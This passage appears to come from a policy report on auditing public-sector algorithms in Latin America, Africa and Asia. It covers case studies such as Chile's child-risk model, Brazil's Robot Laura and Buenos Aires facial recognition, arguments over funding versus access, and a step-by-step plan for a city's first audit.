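Detection also varied by age. In tests of the Chilean prototype, a single model for all ages identified about 69% of separated children aged three or under and 78% of those aged 14 or 15. A model for the youngest group alone identified 74%, but age-specific models did worse than the single model for the older groups. Using the age-specific model for small children and the single model for teenagers might therefore have identified more of both. Derechos Digitales could not find out which version the ministry chose.

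Eticas also found that the model flagged children with national citizenship as high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, many of whom have no national identity number and so barely appear in the records. Indigenous children got higher scores than others, although the developers had removed indigenous status from the data. The model had 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. These differences are worth investigating, but they don't prove that the model is unfair, because an accurate model would give higher scores to a group in which separations really are more common. To judge whether the scores are fair, a reader would need each group's actual separation rate, which the published summary leaves out.

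The commissioning institutions never released the report, so nobody outside them knows whether the ministry followed any of its advice. Yet Derechos Digitales found several of the same problems without access to the children's data. It obtained the developers' final report through a transparency request and spotted the missing teenagers, the substitute target, the imbalance between mothers and fathers, and the lack of a false alarm rate. Only the official auditors had the data needed to compare scores across groups, but much of the audit could be done by reading the developers' report carefully.

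### Other audits in Brazil, Argentina and India

Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. IDB's *Robô Laura* (2021) is the full report of an audit by two Eticas researchers, advised by a computer scientist at a university in Barcelona. The IDB says the company that makes the system took part voluntarily, which makes this a second-party audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call it "second-party" in their text but "third-party" in a table.

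The auditors interviewed developers and clinical staff and analysed 2,874 records from one hospital. The model predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred, which its makers intended because a false alarm does less harm than a missed patient. Among patients aged 18 to 39, about 68% of the alarms for men were correct but only 39% of those for women. The system also missed at-risk women in this age group more often than men. Few young women die in hospital, so part of this difference could be chance. The makers adjust the system for each of its more than 40 sites, so the finding may not apply to the other hospitals, but it is a good reason to check them.

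In Salta, a province in northern Argentina, the government used a model to predict which girls would become pregnant. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires had no access to the system, so they reconstructed its method from published descriptions. They found bias in the database and contamination of the training data, which usually means that some of the data used to test a model was also used to train it. Local academics evidently had the skills to do this without a foreign firm.

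The law allowed the city of Buenos Aires to use its facial recognition cameras only to look for fugitives. Two civil-society organisations, ODIA and CELS, challenged the system in court, and the judge ordered technical examinations. These showed that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional in 2022. The evidence of these searches came from usage records, not from tests of the software's accuracy. The examiners needed knowledge of databases and, above all, a judge's order.

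Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links records from different databases to decide who can receive welfare. The government refused access, so Amnesty published its planned method and its human rights findings instead. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes access to data as a strong barrier for independent auditors generally.

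### Money, skills or permission

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare because nobody pays for them. They say people would learn to do the work if funders required and paid for independent audits. But in a section of the same paper headed "State capacity as the binding constraint", they call institutions the hardest obstacle.

The two claims are partly about different things. The first is about the supply of auditors, and the second is about whether a government can act on the output of an AI system or the findings of an audit. A landslide warning, for example, is useless if nobody can carry it to the village. But only one of these problems can be the obstacle whose removal would help most, and the cases are a rough test of which one it is.

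| System | Who had the skills | How they got access | Is the full report public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-risk scores, probably Chile | Eticas | Through the funder | No |
| Public job matching, unnamed Latin American country | Eticas | Through a commissioned audit | No |
| Robot Laura, Brazil | Eticas and an academic adviser in Spain | The company volunteered | Yes |
| Pregnancy model, Salta | University of Buenos Aires | Public documents only | Yes |
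| Facial recognition, Buenos Aires | Technical examiners | Court order | Findings are public |
| Welfare records, Telangana | Amnesty International | The government refused | Method and human rights findings only |

Money matters. Robot Laura's audit would not have happened without the IDB, and the child-welfare and job-matching audits also depended on whoever paid for them. But those last two had money, skilled auditors and plenty of data (the job-matching audit covered more than 25,000 registered job seekers), and they still did not inform the public because the client decided not to publish. In Telangana, permission was lacking. More funding for auditors or more courses in auditing would not have solved these problems.

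There is little evidence that funding audits builds local skills. The IDB paid for auditors from Spain, and five years later Robot Laura is still the only audit of its kind that Galdon Clavell and Magaard can find in the region. This doesn't refute their argument that skills follow funding, because one commission every few years is hardly enough to build a profession. They point out that environmental assessors appeared across the developing world once banks made environmental assessments a condition of loans. Few auditors would be needed at first. If an audit takes three people three months, 100 audits a year would occupy 75 full-time auditors across all five regions.

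Requiring audits may achieve little on its own. New York City requires employers that use hiring algorithms to get an annual bias audit, and it has enough auditors, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered published an audit. A development bank has more leverage because it can withhold the next payment. About a dozen institutions provide most of the estimated $350 million to $600 million a year for AI in development, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its funding.

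Their remedy is therefore better than their diagnosis. A funder that attaches conditions to its money can pay the auditor and also demand access and publication, which were missing more often than skills in the cases above. But those cases include only audits that somebody attempted. They do not show how many audits never began because a city did not know whom to ask, and for those a lack of skills could easily be the main obstacle.

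### Who could do the work locally

Universities are the most obvious candidates to audit public systems. GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at Chile's Adolfo Ibáñez University, has assessed bias and transparency in more than a dozen of them since 2021. The project began with funding from the IDB's innovation laboratory and a focus on public purchasing, according to Índice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms*. Agencies do some of the checking themselves with GobLab's tools. Chile's finance ministry, the Ministerio de Hacienda, reports that the social security regulator planned to measure bias in its handling of medical leave claims, and that the civil service was trying out a standard transparency sheet for a model used in senior appointments.

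GobLab also helped to build the Child Alert prototype with CSDA, a New Zealand research centre whose *Alerta Ninez Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model (Proof of Concept)* describes the contract, so it could not credibly audit that system. Conflicts like this are hard to avoid where one laboratory has most of the expertise, because the government will want it both to build systems and to check them. Universities in neighbouring countries could solve the problem by auditing each other's work. The Buenos Aires team that examined Salta's model would have been a reasonable choice to audit Chile's.

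Unlike universities and charities, state audit offices can usually require public bodies to hand over records. Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, has ordered regular reviews of how well federal bodies manage AI, and has also ordered the development of its own method for auditing algorithms. TCU (2024), a later review by the court's specialist technology unit, examines the risks to Brazil's national AI strategy. The court also has technical staff, and TCU (2025) presents ChatTCU, an in-house assistant that can automate tasks for auditors. But neither using AI to audit spending nor reviewing a strategy tests an AI system itself, for example to find which patients a hospital system misses.

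Uganda and India are further from having state auditors who test AI models, as far as the public evidence shows. Uganda's example is a chatbot that summarises public audit reports, which makes them easier to read but does not check any algorithms. India's Comptroller and Auditor General has experience with public technology such as Punjab's emergency line, and could apply that experience to automated decisions. Offices at this stage could use the Swiss Federal Audit Office's guide instead of inventing a method. It covers an AI system from planning to retirement, in separate modules that auditors can combine with their ordinary project audits. A city would still have to persuade national auditors to examine its system, since they mostly audit national bodies.

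Civil-society groups can act without an invitation, as ODIA, CELS and Derechos Digitales did, but few have the staff for it. In a survey by CIVICUS, an international alliance of such groups, only 17% of respondents said their organisation tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated, and a lack of resources was among the main obstacles. Their most realistic contribution may be to request documents, collect complaints and find affected people for an auditor to interview.

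A team with little experience can start from *Responsible AI Assessments* (Martín Zamorano, González Vizuet and colleagues, 2024), an open guide that Eticas wrote with GIZ, Germany's development agency. It sets out a scoping call, a detailed working session with the developers, and a report on risks and remedies. Separate parts contain questions to ask and statistical tests to run. Seven specialists from Africa and Asia helped shape the method, which was first tried on seven projects in six countries. The guide states that such an assessment is not a formal audit, and recommends bringing in outside assessors.

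By 2026, Eticas and GIZ had used the method on thirteen systems, including crop-disease detection in Ghana, landslide warnings in Rwanda and a chatbot for government services in Kenya. For a tool in Uganda that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the assessors recommended including more women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before releasing any of the data. In a farming-advice service in Kenya and India, they found careful checks of the answers but no organised defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the AI reads. They also assessed a crop-mapping project in Telangana, the state that refused Amnesty, but this project's developers had a friendly funder and less to fear from the result.

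Most of the thirteen systems were at an early stage, when changes are easy to make, so the assessments could not measure how well the systems worked for farmers or patients. Eticas found something to improve in all of them, as an assessor nearly always will. It would be more useful to know how many teams made the changes. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that a team gains no certificate, contract or extra funding for doing so. The programme behind the assessments ran from 2019 to 2026, according to GIZ's *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (2026). If its African and Asian experts keep doing such work for other clients, that will be decent evidence that paid demand creates lasting skills.

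### A city's first audit

A city's first audit should be narrow enough to finish. *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* (Aránguiz Villagrán, 2022) covers when to audit, what data the auditor needs and who should see the results. In the steps below, the city decides on publication before it chooses an auditor, so that nobody can bargain over publication once the findings are known. The example is again the health department with X-ray software in 40 clinics.

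1. **Choose one system.** Each department lists its automated systems, what they decide and whether anyone records what happens afterwards. The best candidate can do serious harm and has usable records. A chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection can wait.

2. **Write down the question.** "Is the software fair and accurate?" is too vague to answer. "What share of people with tuberculosis does the software pass as healthy, and is it higher at some clinics?" is specific. The department should also decide what it will do with the answer, for instance lower the threshold if the share is above 20%.

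3. **Secure the records.** The auditor needs the scores, the thresholds in use, the dates of software updates and the laboratory results, with names removed. Access to the model's inner workings helps but is often unnecessary. The city's tuberculosis register, for example, shows which confirmed patients had a screening X-ray in the previous six months. If 200 did and the software had passed 30 of them as healthy, it missed about 15%, give or take five percentage points. Some of the 30 may have fallen ill after the X-ray. On the other hand, people whom the software missed and nobody has yet diagnosed are not in the register, so the true share could well be higher.

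4. **Agree on publication.** The contract should name a date and give the auditor the right to publish the full report. The department might get 30 days to correct factual errors and close security holes, and it may remove personal data but not findings. Calling the system a pilot should not be an exemption. Chilean officials used that argument to withhold information about the Child Alert System more than a year after its trials began.

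5. **Choose the auditors.** This rules out anyone who built, sold, funded or runs the system, or who hopes to sell its replacement. A sensible team is an experienced auditor from elsewhere, a data analyst from a local university and a radiologist from a hospital that doesn't use the software. The fee must not depend on the result.

6. **Try it on 100 records.** Missing dates and mismatched patient numbers are common, and it's cheaper to discover them now than halfway through. If only 40 of the 100 records can be matched to a laboratory result, the department should fix its record-keeping and postpone the rest. The auditors then analyse the full set, visit a few clinics to see how staff use the scores, and show the department their draft.

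7. **Publish the report with a reply.** The department states which recommendations it accepts, who will carry them out and by when. The auditors return after six months to check.

An audit of this size needn't be expensive. At invented daily fees, 15 days of the experienced auditor at $700, 40 days of the analyst at $150, 10 days of the radiologist at $250 and four days of a lawyer at $250 would cost $20,000. That is about 9% of the $220,000 a year the department spends on its permanent team and licences, or about 3% a year if it repeats the audit every three years. A donor could reasonably include the audit in the original grant.

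The analyst should work on every stage, not just prepare the data. The analyst could then lead the next audit, with the experienced auditor reviewing the work for five days instead of 15. This would cut the cost to $13,000.
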